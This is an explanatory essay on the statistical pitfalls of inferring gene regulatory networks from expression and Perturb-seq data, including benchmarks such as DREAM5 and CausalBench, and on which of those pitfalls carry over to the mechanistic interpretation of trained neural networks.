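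Knockoffs can fail to exclude a false edge created by a confounder. Suppose the growth rate drives both a transcription factor T and a gene G, so that they correlate at 0.64, and no other measured transcription factor follows the growth rate. The copy of T, which the analyst builds without looking at G, can then be uncorrelated with both T and G. T's correlation with G exceeds its copy's by 0.64, a larger margin than the true regulator B had in the cascade. Selecting T is not an error by the procedure's own definition, because the guarantee covers only statistical dependence, which is a weaker claim than regulation. *The Methodology of Knockoffs* defines a predictor as irrelevant only if the target is independent of it given all the other predictors, and G does depend on T in this sense.

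Protein activity that mRNA levels do not reflect has the same effect. As with partial correlation, when B is measured poorly, A remains associated with C even after controlling for B, so A tends to score higher than its copy.

The conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations, so it is only as strong as the evidence against them. Poor copies would also raise the observed error rate. The choice of gold standard can bias that rate in either direction. Binding does not prove regulation, so a standard based on it will count some false edges as true and make the error rate look too low. A binding experiment under a single growth condition can miss real targets and make the rate look too high. Still, confounding is the most plausible main cause, because mRNA only weakly reflects the activity of many transcription factors in *E. coli*.

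In a 2025 retrospective, *Gene regulatory network inference is a venus fly trap for quants*, Kernfeld describes what happened when he tried to correct for batch effects, the differences between groups of samples that were processed separately. The AUPR fell, and the analysis lost "95% of our power". The error rates were probably still wrong, but too few discoveries remained to tell. (If two edges in a list of ten are false, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.)

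One likely reason for the loss is that the same variation contains both confounding and signal. A change in growth conditions alters the expression of many unrelated genes, but it also switches transcription factors on and off, which makes their targets vary together. Subtracting the broad pattern therefore removes some of the signal along with some of the confounding. Kernfeld suspects that the data may be "hopelessly confounded" by batch effects, by regulation that occurs after the cell makes the mRNA, or by both.

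### Learning from known targets

If expression data are not enough, an analyst can add edges that biologists have already established. Some methods train a separate classifier for each transcription factor on the expression profiles of its known targets, then score other genes by how well their profiles match. These methods don't require the transcription factor's own mRNA level to follow its activity. But Petri, Altmann and colleagues (2015), in *Addressing false discoveries in network inference*, found that the usual way of measuring their accuracy is badly misleading.

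One study trained classifiers to predict regulatory edges using 2,442 yeast microarrays and 24,462 known edges from 153 transcription factors. It tested them by cross-validation, which repeatedly withholds some of the transcription factor–gene pairs, trains on the rest and scores the withheld ones. The AUROC for the whole network was 0.784. The study then replaced the known edges with random ones, keeping the number of targets per transcription factor and the number of regulators per gene. The whole-network AUROC was then 0.798, slightly higher than with the real edges. When calculated separately for each transcription factor, the AUROC fell to 0.5, the value expected by chance.

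This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data is absent from each of the groups. Classifiers trained on many known targets gave higher scores to all genes. Suppose one transcription factor has 500 targets among 1,000 genes and another has ten. If every score for the first is higher than every score for the second, and the order is otherwise random, the AUROC is 0.5 for each but 0.82 for the pooled list. Most true edges are near the top of that list only because they belong to the first transcription factor.

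Cross-validation hides the problem because it withholds individual edges, but the remaining edges still show which transcription factors have many targets. A classifier trained on two thirds of a long list of targets gives high scores to every gene, including the withheld third of the targets.

The inferred network was also distorted. Petri and colleagues set a cut-off at which half of the predicted edges were already known, and estimated the false discovery rate from scores in random networks. The rate was 22% overall and 44% for Ste12, a transcription factor with many known targets. Seventy-two of the 153 transcription factors had no predicted edges, even when their best scores were well above any in the random networks.

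To correct this, Petri and colleagues rescaled each score:

new score = (score − median random score) / (highest random score − median random score)

The random scores come from transcription factors in the randomised networks with the same number of targets, so a new score above 1 never occurs by chance in those networks. At the same 50% precision, the correction reduced the estimated FDR to 1.4%, with predictions for 138 transcription factors. The final network contained 9,362 new edges, and Petri and colleagues expected fewer than 150 false positives in total.

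A low false discovery rate (FDR) against random networks shows that the new genes resemble a transcription factor's known targets more than they resemble a random set of genes. They could do so without being targets themselves, if they respond to the same growth conditions or share a different regulator, so the FDR can understate the share of false edges. The correction removes the bias towards transcription factors with many targets, but not this confounding.

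### Missing edges, better data or weaker claims

Real edges missing from the gold standard might explain the difference between 20% and 33% in the corrected network of Cosgrove and colleagues, since their version of RegulonDB covered fewer than half of *E. coli*'s genes. Missing edges cannot explain the difference in the uncorrected network, because *E. coli* would need about 45 regulators per gene for only 20% of that network's 244,460 edges to be false. They are also a less convincing explanation for the results of Kernfeld and colleagues, who adjusted for them.

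Kernfeld recommends that researchers stop refining models and determine what information the data contain and what further data they need. Deliberate perturbations are the obvious source of such data. In *Distilling direct effects via conditional differential gene expression analysis*, Gu, Skelton and colleagues (2026) applied knockoffs to a Perturb-seq experiment with 1,284 perturbations to find genes whose expression was still associated with a perturbation after accounting for all other measured genes. This removed about 70% of the connections that a standard comparison had found, and the remaining connections could explain about 70% of the standard ones.

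A Perturb-seq experiment rules out confounders if cells receive guide RNAs at random, but a hidden intermediate can still make an indirect effect look direct. Gu and colleagues demonstrated control of the false discovery rate (FDR) in simulations. When they checked the Perturb-seq results, the remaining connections included a larger share of known protein interactions, which is encouraging but does not measure how many of the connections are false.

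The remaining option is to make a weaker claim. If the knockoff copies are good, they can support the claim that a gene's expression depends on a transcription factor's mRNA in a way the other measured transcription factors do not explain. This is enough to choose candidates for an experiment, but not to predict the effect of reducing that transcription factor's expression.

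## Tests against gene knockdowns

Most tests on living cells so far have compared inferred edges with a database of known ones. When the two disagree, the method may be wrong, or the database may be incomplete or describe a different type of cell. Knockdowns provide a standard that does not depend on what biologists have already published. An experimenter can reduce the expression of gene A and check whether the expression of gene B changes. It should change if the inferred network contains an edge from A to B, and stay the same if the network contains no path from A to B.

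But indirect targets of A respond to the knockdown too, so a method can do very well on this kind of test without telling direct effects from indirect ones.

### A Perturb-seq screen

A Perturb-seq screen produces a table with one row per cell, listing the cell's mRNA counts and the gene its guide RNA targeted. Cells whose guide targets no gene serve as controls. Since cells receive guides at random, the groups should not differ systematically in growth conditions, cell cycle or any other pre-existing factor. The effect of knocking down gene A on gene B is then the difference in B's mRNA counts between the cells labelled A and the controls.

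In *PSGRN*, Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) filtered two widely used screens, one in K562 cells (a human leukaemia line) and one in RPE1 cells (from the retina). The K562 screen started with 310,385 cells and 2,058 targeted genes. They dropped a target if its own expression fell by less than 30%, if fewer than 50 genes changed significantly, or if too few cells remained. They also removed cells in which the knockdown had not worked well. This left 622 targets in K562 cells, with a median of 162 cells each, and 383 targets in RPE1 cells, with a median of 144.

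The filter keeps only genes whose loss substantially disturbs the cell, and many of them do not encode transcription factors. For example, *RPL8*, a hub in the networks that Song and colleagues inferred for K562 cells, encodes part of the ribosome, which builds proteins. A shortage of ribosomes can change the expression of many genes even though the ribosome does not regulate any of them directly.

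### Genes that a protein binds and genes that respond

The genes that a transcription factor binds in experiments hardly overlap with the genes that respond when its level changes, although its direct targets should be in both sets. *Dual threshold optimization and network inference reveal convergent evidence* (2020) compared the two sets for 97 yeast transcription factors. The median factor bound 17 genes, and deleting it changed the expression of 318, but only three genes were in both sets. For 25 of the factors, none of the bound genes responded. In K562 cells, the median share of bound genes that responded was below 0.5%.

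A bound gene may not respond because the protein occupies the site too rarely, a similar transcription factor takes over, or the protein needs a partner that is absent. Many genes respond without being bound, and most of these are indirect targets.

Keeping only the genes that are both bound and responsive can still leave many false targets. For the yeast transcription factor Gln3, 53% of the bound genes responded to its deletion, but so did 43% of all genes. Suppose Gln3 binds 100 genes, and every functional binding site produces a response. The 47 genes that did not respond must then have nonfunctional sites. If genes with nonfunctional sites respond at the background rate of 43%, there must be about 82 of them, including about 35 that respond for some other reason. About two thirds of the 53 responding genes would then be false targets.

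The study therefore required, at a minimum, that the overlap be larger than chance would produce and that it could mathematically contain 80% of the true targets with no more than 20% false ones. With the original data, only 27 of yeast's 183 transcription factors met both requirements.

Binding and response agreed better when researchers switched on each transcription factor and measured expression 15 minutes later, which left the cell little time to make intermediate proteins. For Gln3, the share of all genes that responded fell from 43% to 24%, while the share of bound genes that responded rose from 53% to 60%. Using both sets of expression data and choosing the cut-offs for binding and response together raised the number of acceptable transcription factors to 60. Processing the expression data with an inference program, NetProphet, raised it to 84. NetProphet combines the response to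 each perturbation with other evidence, including how well a transcription factor's mRNA predicts a target's mRNA across many experiments. Inference can thus add information to perturbation data, although the standard for acceptability excludes only clear failures and does not show that the remaining targets are real.

These results also change how to interpret the DREAM5 scores for yeast. The yeast gold standard is based on binding, and many genes in it may not respond to the transcription factor under any condition in the expression data.

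### Signalling networks in HPN-DREAM

The first large contest to score networks on unseen interventions was about signalling proteins rather than genes. Cells switch many of these proteins on and off by attaching phosphate groups, and instruments can measure the altered form. Measuring it avoids a major weakness of mRNA data, which are often a poor guide to protein activity.

*Inferring causal molecular networks* (Hill, Heiser and colleagues, 2016) describes the contest, called HPN-DREAM. Teams received measurements of about 45 proteins over time in four breast cancer cell lines, each under eight stimuli, and had to infer a separate network for each of the 32 combinations. The data included untreated controls and experiments with three drugs that inhibit particular signalling proteins. The organisers withheld the results for a fourth drug, which inhibits the protein mTOR.

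To score a network, the organisers listed every protein it placed downstream of mTOR and compared the list with the proteins that changed when they applied the drug. For example, if a network contained the path mTOR → X → Y, both X and Y should have changed. The path itself did not have to be correct, since mTOR → Y → X would give the same list. The organisers repeated the comparison at different cut-offs for edge confidence to calculate an AUROC.

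Eight teams did significantly better than chance in at least half of the 32 contexts. The best team had a mean AUROC of 0.78, and a combination of all the submissions reached 0.80. This was encouraging evidence that methods can predict which proteins an intervention will affect without data from that intervention. But the team in second place submitted a network built entirely from existing biological knowledge, without using the protein measurements. When Hill and colleagues combined all the teams' networks of prior knowledge, the result scored 0.79, almost the same as the combination of all the submissions.

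The measurements did contain useful information, because teams that used no prior knowledge scored up to 0.71. Results also depended heavily on how a team combined the measurements with prior knowledge, since the prior network that came second by itself was part of both the winning entry and the entry that came 43rd. Biologists have studied mTOR intensively, so the choice of mTOR may have favoured prior knowledge. We also cannot judge from one drug how well a network would predict interventions on less familiar proteins.

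### CausalBench

Perturb-seq made such a test possible with hundreds of interventions. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) turned the K562 and RPE1 screens into *CausalBench*, a public benchmark with 622 knockdowns in one cell line, 383 in the other and nearly 163,000 cells in each. They gave the inference methods 80% of the cells and kept 20% for scoring, with every knockdown appearing in both parts. Each method returned a list of directed edges.

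One of the benchmark's two main scores, the mean Wasserstein distance, measures how strong the effects are along the predicted edges. For an edge from A to B, it compares the expression of B in control cells with its expression in cells where A is knocked down. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the knockdown lowers B by 0.5 in every cell, the distance is 0.5. The score is the average distance over all predicted edges, and higher is better.

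The false omission rate measures what the network leaves out. The scoring program draws random pairs of genes with no path between them in the predicted network, and tests whether knocking down one gene significantly changes the other. The false omission rate is the share of these pairs that show an effect:

false omission rate = false negatives / (false negatives + true negatives)

A lower false omission rate is better, but even a perfect network would score about 5%, because the test gives a false positive for 5% of pairs with no effect. A short list of strong edges does well on the Wasserstein distance but badly on the false omission rate, and a long list tends to do the opposite.

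Chevalley and colleagues compared eight methods that used only the control cells with four that also used the knockdowns, and found no major difference between the groups. In theory, the second group should have had a large advantage, because interventions can distinguish between networks that produce identical observational data. GIES, which searches for the best-scoring network using both kinds of data, did not beat GES, its counterpart for observational data. GRNBoost, a tree-based relative of GENIE3 that ignores interventions, ranked first in K562 cells. Sortnregress, which exploits differences in how much each gene's expression varies, ranked first in RPE1 cells. Most methods also did not improve consistently when given more knockdowns.

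Chevalley and colleagues point to scale as one cause. Most of the methods could not handle all the genes at once, so the researchers split the genes into groups and inferred a network for each group. If A and C are in one group and B is in another, the cascade A → B → C looks like a direct link from A to C, and a regulator outside the group becomes a confounder. Many of the methods also assume no feedback loops or hidden causes, and some assume linear effects.

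### The contest that followed

In 2023 the organisers invited researchers to do better. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, report that the leading entries all compared cells with a knockdown directly with the controls. The simplest, MeanDifference, ranks each pair of genes by

|mean of B in control cells − mean of B in cells with A knocked down|

and returns the top of the list. BetterBoost tests whether the two distributions of B differ, ranks pairs by the p-value and uses GRNBoost's score to break ties. The table compares some of the entries with older methods.

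| Method | Uses knockdowns | Wasserstein, K562 | False omissions, K562 | Wasserstein, RPE1 | False omissions, RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost | No | 0.133 | 12.6% | 0.110 | 11.0% |
| Sortnregress | No | 0.171 | 18.4% | 0.170 | 11.4% |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 18.3% | 0.143 | 14.0% |
| DCDI-G (neural network) | Yes | 0.183 | 18.2% | 0.188 | 13.5% |
| SparseRC | Yes | 0.357 | 16.5% | 0.318 | 11.4% |
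| Guanlab, top 5,000 edges | Yes | 0.386 | 13.8% | 0.350 | 7.2% |
| MeanDifference, top 5,000 | Yes | 0.442 | 14.3% | 0.384 | 7.8% |
| MeanDifference, top 1,000 | Yes | 0.590 | 17.0% | 0.712 | 12.2% |

The Guanlab entry later became PSGRN, which works as follows for each ordered pair of genes A and B:

1. It pools the cells in which A is down with an equal number of controls, and calculates the correlation between A and B.
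2. It provisionally labels the pair as an edge if the correlation is above 0.1 in absolute value.
3. It records the average expression of A and B in the controls and in the cells with the knockdown.
4. It trains a set of small decision trees to predict the provisional labels from these four averages, and uses the trees' scores to rank all the pairs again.

The last step works because the trees can't reproduce every accidental correlation from only four averages, so they learn the broad pattern that most of the labels share. Pooling also matters, because knocking down A creates a large difference in A between the two halves of the pool, so A and B correlate if B responds.

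PSGRN clearly improved with more interventional data. Song and colleagues tested its top 1,000 edges in K562 cells on held-out cells. Knocking down the regulator significantly changed the target's expression for 81% of these edges when PSGRN used 5% of the interventional data, and for 99.5% when it used all of it. For the top 5,000 edges, the share rose from 47% to 96%. MeanDifference still did slightly better in K562 cells.

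PSGRN did better than MeanDifference when Song and colleagues compared the edges with databases, but those databases mainly list proteins that form complexes or work together. The genes for such proteins often have correlated expression, and PSGRN's provisional labels are based on correlation, so its advantage may be weak evidence that it detects regulation better. Even with this advantage, its top 5,000 edges recovered only 6% of the listed pairs in K562 cells and 13% in RPE1 cells.

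### Why such a simple calculation did so well

MeanDifference estimates nearly the same quantity that the Wasserstein score measures. It calculates the effect of each knockdown in 80% of the cells, and the benchmark measures the same effect in the other 20%. A high score therefore shows that the effects are reproducible and that the method has found the largest ones, but not that it has correctly inferred how the genes are connected.

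In fact, a correct network can have a lower Wasserstein score than an incorrect one. Take the cascade A → B → C, in which each gene changes the next by 0.8, and add a gene D that B regulates weakly, with an effect of 0.3. The average effect along the three true edges is 0.63. MeanDifference would replace the weak edge from B to D with the false shortcut from A to C, whose effect is 0.64, and raise the average to 0.75. The false omission rate does not penalise the shortcut either, because it tests only pairs that the network leaves unconnected. (It also does not penalise a method for correctly leaving out the shortcut, since a path from A to C remains through B.)

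The older causal methods had the harder task of finding a network that explains all the effects together. Their low scores are still a failure, because an accurate network should include many strong effects. But the winning methods succeeded largely because their task was easier, and Chevalley and colleagues warn that many of the edges those methods found are probably indirect.

The winning methods also depend on having data from the relevant knockdown. With only a quarter of the interventions, the Wasserstein score for MeanDifference's top 1,000 edges in K562 cells fell from 0.590 to 0.401. SparseRC's score fell less, from 0.357 to 0.291, and it had the lowest false omission rate. SparseRC fits a single network to all the data and assumes that only a few initial disturbances explain each cell's state. PSGRN can make some predictions about genes that nobody has knocked down. In a test on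 such genes, its average Wasserstein score was more than twice GRNBoost's.

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, provide the best evidence on where the causal methods fail. They simulated networks of ten genes, with a knockdown of every gene and no measurement noise, and measured accuracy with the F0.5 score, which weights precision more heavily than recall and has a maximum of 1. Under these conditions, causal methods did better, as theory predicts. AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated causal systems, scored 0.92, and DCDI scored 0.90. MeanDifference scored 0.80 because it included indirect effects, and GRNBoost2 scored 0.53 because it often reversed the direction of an edge.

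The advantage shrank as the simulations became more realistic. DCDI needed thousands of cells to be competitive and did not finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes. When Sprengel and Velten added the noise and false zeros of single-cell sequencing to networks of 40 genes, MeanDifference did best.

They then applied the methods to a real screen of melanoma cells with 221 usable knockdowns and an average of 160 cells per target. MeanDifference usually scored highest, and many of the other methods were close to random. The inferred networks also had little in common. At 221 genes, the two most similar networks shared only 4.8% of all the edges found in either one. If each had 1,000 edges, they would share about 92. Even if every edge in both networks were correct, each network would be missing nearly half of the true edges or more.

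### Predicting knockdowns that nobody has tried

An accurate network should also let researchers predict the effect of a new knockdown. This is a stricter test than CausalBench's main one because the method cannot use measurements of the same knockdown in other cells. Such predictions would also be useful in practice because laboratories cannot knock down every gene in every type of cell, let alone every combination.

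GEARS, a neural network from 2023, predicts the effect of an unseen knockdown from its training data and a graph of known relationships between genes. According to *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, it outperformed an older neural network, a baseline that predicts no change, and a method that passes the effect along the edges of an inferred gene regulatory network. Other groups then trained foundation models, which are large, general-purpose neural networks, on millions of unperturbed cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect one another. Two of them, scGPT and scFoundation, were presented as able to predict the effects of perturbations.

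In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other neural networks against much simpler calculations. One task used K562 cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the results for the other half. The baseline added the two genes' separate effects, so if gene A raises a target by 1 and gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5. Every model had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

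Simple addition works well because most combinations show few departures from it. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 significant departures among 124,000 measurements, or about 4%. Predicting these departures would be the main reason to use a more complex model, but none of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the controls.

The other task was to predict single knockdowns of genes absent from the training data. One baseline gave the same answer for every gene, namely the average expression across all the training knockdowns. Another was a linear model:

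Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the expression of every gene after every knockdown, and b is the average just described. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, each row of P does the same for a knocked-down gene, and W determines how the two descriptions combine. No neural network consistently beat either baseline.

The average is hard to beat because many knockdowns have effects in common. If most of them slow growth, the average will predict the resulting changes without information about which gene was targeted. *Systema*, which presents a framework for evaluating these predictions, reports that simple averages did about as well as GEARS, scGPT and a third model across ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports a simple baseline that outperforms the best neural networks.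 As with the Inferelator, good predictions of expression are therefore weak evidence that a model contains the right network.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did consistently improve predictions when they took the numbers in P from knockdowns in a different cell line, using RPE1 data to help predict K562 cells and vice versa. This linear model beat all the others. Gene descriptions from foundation models, which had learned from huge collections of unperturbed cells, gave only a small benefit. A modest amount of data from other interventions therefore helped more in predicting interventions than a very large amount of observational data. The test used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and did not exclude knockdowns that might have failed.

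Predicted knockdowns could in turn help with network inference. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that fills in missing knockdowns before one of the CausalBench challenge methods infers the network. Filling them in significantly lowered the false omission rate. However, this rate includes both direct and indirect effects, so the improvement does not show that the additional edges are direct.

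### Disagreement over the metrics

Newer results are less one-sided but do not reverse the earlier ones. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets using 24 metrics. The data included a screen of 150 genes from the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest in predicting the effects of perturbations. They tested how well the methods predicted the effects of unseen single perturbations, predicted the effects of combinations, and transferred a known effect to a new type of cell.

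Which method looked best depended heavily on the metric. On most datasets, the correlation between predicted and measured expression was above 0.95 for unseen perturbations. But this correlation can be high even if a model learns nothing about the knockdown. Suppose expression varies between genes with a standard deviation of 1, and a knockdown raises 20 of 1,000 genes by 1 each. Predicting no change gives a correlation of 0.99 and misses all 20 genes.

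Comparing predicted and measured *changes* removes this problem, but when the true changes are small, noise makes up much of what the metric compares, so even a good model can score badly. Li and colleagues found that small perturbations looked easiest to predict when they scored total expression and hardest when they scored changes.

They also checked whether the genes predicted to change most did so. PerturbNet identified an average of 56% of the top changed genes after single perturbations absent from its training data, while most other methods often failed to identify them reliably. PerturbNet predicts a distribution of cells rather than just an average cell. Statistical tests for changed genes depend on the variation between cells as well as the average, and foundation models tended to predict too little variation. For combinations of perturbations that had each appeared separately in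 the training data, addition and linear models remained very competitive and often beat more complex methods. No method reliably transferred effects to new cell types.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, notes that many benchmarks favour simple baselines, but that foundation models do better on some metrics in several newer ones. Its authors feel that "the jury is still out" and sensibly recommend choosing the metric according to the intended use. A biologist looking for the few genes that respond most to a drug target needs a different score from one who wants the overall state of the cell. For gene regulatory networks, the number of correctly identified changes is more relevant than the correlation of total expression, but even a perfect list of changed genes would include indirect targets.

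### Why indirect effects remain

A Perturb-seq experiment normally measures each cell only once. By then, knocking down A in the cascade A → B → C has changed both B and C. Li and colleagues note that it is hard to distinguish the immediate effects of a perturbation from later adaptation without measurements at many time points. The 15-minute measurements in yeast show that earlier readings help, but large screens in human cells rarely include them.

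A more direct solution would be to knock down A while holding B constant. If C no longer responds, A affects C only through B. But this requires knowing which intermediates to hold constant, and 622 genes form 193,131 pairs, while the dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used contains 124. If several intermediates carry the effect, controlling one is not enough.

With a knockdown of every gene, an analyst could instead subtract the effect of the path through B from the total effect of A on C. Measurement error makes this difficult for weak edges. With 160 cells per knockdown, the sampling error is about 0.08 standard deviations for each measured effect and about the same for the calculated direct effect, so a direct effect of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from zero. This is the easiest case, with a single intermediate, no feedback and no dropouts. The errors add up when there are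 many possible paths.

Even exact measurements would not reveal an intermediate that is missing from the table, such as a protein whose activity changes while its mRNA level does not. The experimenter can then be fairly confident that A affects C, but will not know how until someone perturbs or measures the protein itself.

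## Which obstacles carry over to trained neural networks

A trained neural network is a calculation on a computer, so it has no equivalent of a protein that nobody can measure. It consists of units, each with a numerical value, called its activation, that depends on the input. A unit typically computes its activation from the activations in an earlier layer, each multiplied by a trained number called a weight. Language models, which predict the next piece of a text, can have billions of weights. A training program sets these automatically, so the developers do not know in advance how the model will produce its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reverse engineering, which requires splitting the network into simpler parts.

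### What an analyst can measure and change

Several of the worst obstacles to inferring gene networks are absent here, as the table shows.

| | Cell | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables | Protein activity, growth rate, DNA packaging | None inside the network |
| Measurement noise | Single-cell instruments miss most mRNA copies | None beyond rounding |
| Samples | 805 microarrays for *E. coli*, up to millions of single cells | As many inputs as the analyst can afford to run |
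| Perturbations | Partial, sometimes off-target, one measurement per cell | Exact, reversible and repeatable on the same input |
| Wiring | Unknown | Every weight available |
| Right variables | Genes, though mRNA is often a poor guide to the protein | Disputed |

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a trained neural network as a causal model in which the input is the only outside cause. Nothing inside the network is random, so the same input and intervention always produce the same activations and output. Dropouts and unmeasured protein activity, which cause many false edges between genes, have no counterpart in such a network.

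Confounding still occurs because all the units depend on the same input. If snow and huskies tend to appear in the same photos, a unit that responds to snow and a unit that responds to huskies will vary together even if neither affects the other. This is a fan-out in which the input drives both units. An analyst with a complete recording of the network can trace the correlation back to the input, but one who studies a single layer cannot.

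The lack of noise even removes random variation that gene methods rely on. In the cascade A → B → C, partial correlation can show that C follows B rather than A because B has some random variation of its own. If B were exactly 0.8 times A, the two would correlate perfectly, and the formula for the partial correlation of A and C given B would give zero divided by zero.

More inputs do not help if they are all of one kind. In DREAM5, extra arrays from the same growth conditions would not have revealed the targets of RhaR. Similarly, a neural network unit that responds only to Finnish poetry will look inactive on English news. But *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) warns that averaging an effect over diverse inputs can blend several mechanisms into a description that fits none of them.

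The biggest practical difference between neural networks and cells is probably in how researchers can perturb them. A researcher can set a unit to exactly zero and run the same input with and without the change, whereas nobody can sequence the same cell both with and without a knockdown. The researcher can also change unit A while holding unit B at its normal value, which is rarely practical in cells, to separate direct from indirect effects in a cascade. The number of combinations is still a problem, since 10,000 units form about 50 million pairs. But a single backward pass gives the gradient, which describes how a very small change in each unit would affect the output, and biologists have no comparable method.

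Gene network inference tries to discover a network's wiring, which in a trained neural network is already available as a list of weights. But in many layers, every unit connects to every unit in the next, so the true wiring diagram is as much of a hairball as the inferred ones that Maizels and Briscoe complain about. The analyst knows all the connections but still has to work out what they do together.

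### Two units with the same values

Suppose an image classifier gives each photo a score for "husky". One of its units, S, responds to snow, and another, D, responds to the shape of a dog. In the available photos, every dog is a husky, and dogs and snow always appear together, so S and D have equal values on every photo. The score is 2S in the "snow network" and 2D in the "dog network".

| Photo | S | D | Score in either network | Snow network with S set to zero | Dog network with S set to zero |
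|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Husky far away | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Husky close up | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The two networks produce identical recordings, so no analysis of the recordings can show which network made them, even with more photos of the same kind. Like Markov equivalent gene networks, they differ only under intervention. Setting S to zero separates them, and so does looking at the weights, since the weight from S to the score is 2 in the snow network and 0 in the dog network. The difference matters for a photo of a husky on grass, where S is 0 and D is 3. The dog network gives this photo a score of 6, and the snow network gives it 0.

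Many other networks would fit the same photos. For example, if the score is 3D − S, the close-up still scores 6, but setting S to zero raises its score to 9. The recordings therefore do not even determine whether S increases or decreases the score.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the change an intervention makes to the activations, averaged over inputs, is not a linear combination of the differences between recorded activations, the recordings are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof allows the rest of the network to compute a very broad class of functions, and a narrower class could restrict the possible effects.

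Exact equality is an extreme case. If a single photo had S at 3 and D at 2.9, the score would be 6.0 in the snow network and 5.8 in the dog network, and without noise that photo would be enough to tell the two networks apart. In gene data, noise would hide such a small difference. But one photo is enough here because the score is a simple weighted sum. A real language model has many nonlinear steps between a middle layer and the output, and setting a unit to zero can move the activations far from any in the recordings. Small differences in the recordings are then a poor guide to the effect of setting that unit to zero.

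Intervening on one unit at a time can also mislead. Suppose the score is the larger of 2S and 2D, and units S and D both equal 3 on some input. Setting either unit to zero leaves the score at 6, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. Setting both to zero lowers the score to 0. Single-gene knockout screens miss regulators for the same reason when either of two activators can turn a gene on.

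Trained networks can also compensate for the loss of a part. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe experiments that removed attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Later parts of the model partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. They compare this to zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

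Redundancy also limits activation patching, which copies an activation from a network's run on one input into its run on another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a successful patch shows that changing some components is sufficient to change the output. The patch does not show that those components are necessary, or that changing them is the only way to change the output.

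### Are the units the right variables?

A gene network has obvious nodes, but a neural network may not, because many of its units seem to respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that needs more features than it has units stores each feature as an overlapping pattern across many units. If this is right, an analyst who treats single units as nodes is working with the wrong variables.

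The most common tool for finding such patterns is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Its reconstruction is imperfect, which reintroduces a kind of measurement error. Hu and colleagues also note that the decomposition into features is not unique. *Mechanistic Tomography* therefore treats the choice of variables as a hypothesis, because a mechanism that involves few parts in one description can look widely distributed in another.

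Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a unit's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of another model's units interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

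The reaction was mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also sceptical and estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood.

Cammarata's percentages come from preliminary audits, and he says they depend on what counts as one job and on how far the analyst looks into weak activations. Some evidence suggests that weak activations matter little. The pseudonymous blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes a Goodfire experiment in which removing the weakest 92% of activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But even if nearly every unit has a clear job, describing the inputs that activate a unit does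 not show what the network does with it. For example, "snow" is a perfect label for S in both the snow network and the dog network, so the label does not distinguish how the two networks use S.

### Features of the data or features of the model

In 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, then at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that decomposing activations one layer at a time is likely to find features of the data instead of features of the model. By features of the model they meant the quantities that the network's own computations use. They described four problems:

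- **Unused structure.** A network takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but all the data happen to lie on a complicated curve. The activations follow the curve too, and an analyst may think the network makes use of it.
- **A different dictionary.** Suppose the activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE might divide the curve into 500 short segments, while later layers use 100 directions that describe some stretches finely and others coarsely.
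- **The wrong combinations.** A network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will learn one for each combination, because then only one feature has to be active at a time instead of two.
- **By-products.** Ten units together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the one weighted sum of them that does so. The activations also vary in other directions that nothing uses, and nothing in the activations marks out the right one. In a layer of 40,000 units that computes 80,000 such functions, the groups of ten must overlap, which makes the right directions much harder to find.

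Unused structure and by-products closely resemble the husky example, since in each case the activations contain variation that may not affect the output. The two dictionary problems have a weaker parallel in biology, where genes supply a natural set of variables.

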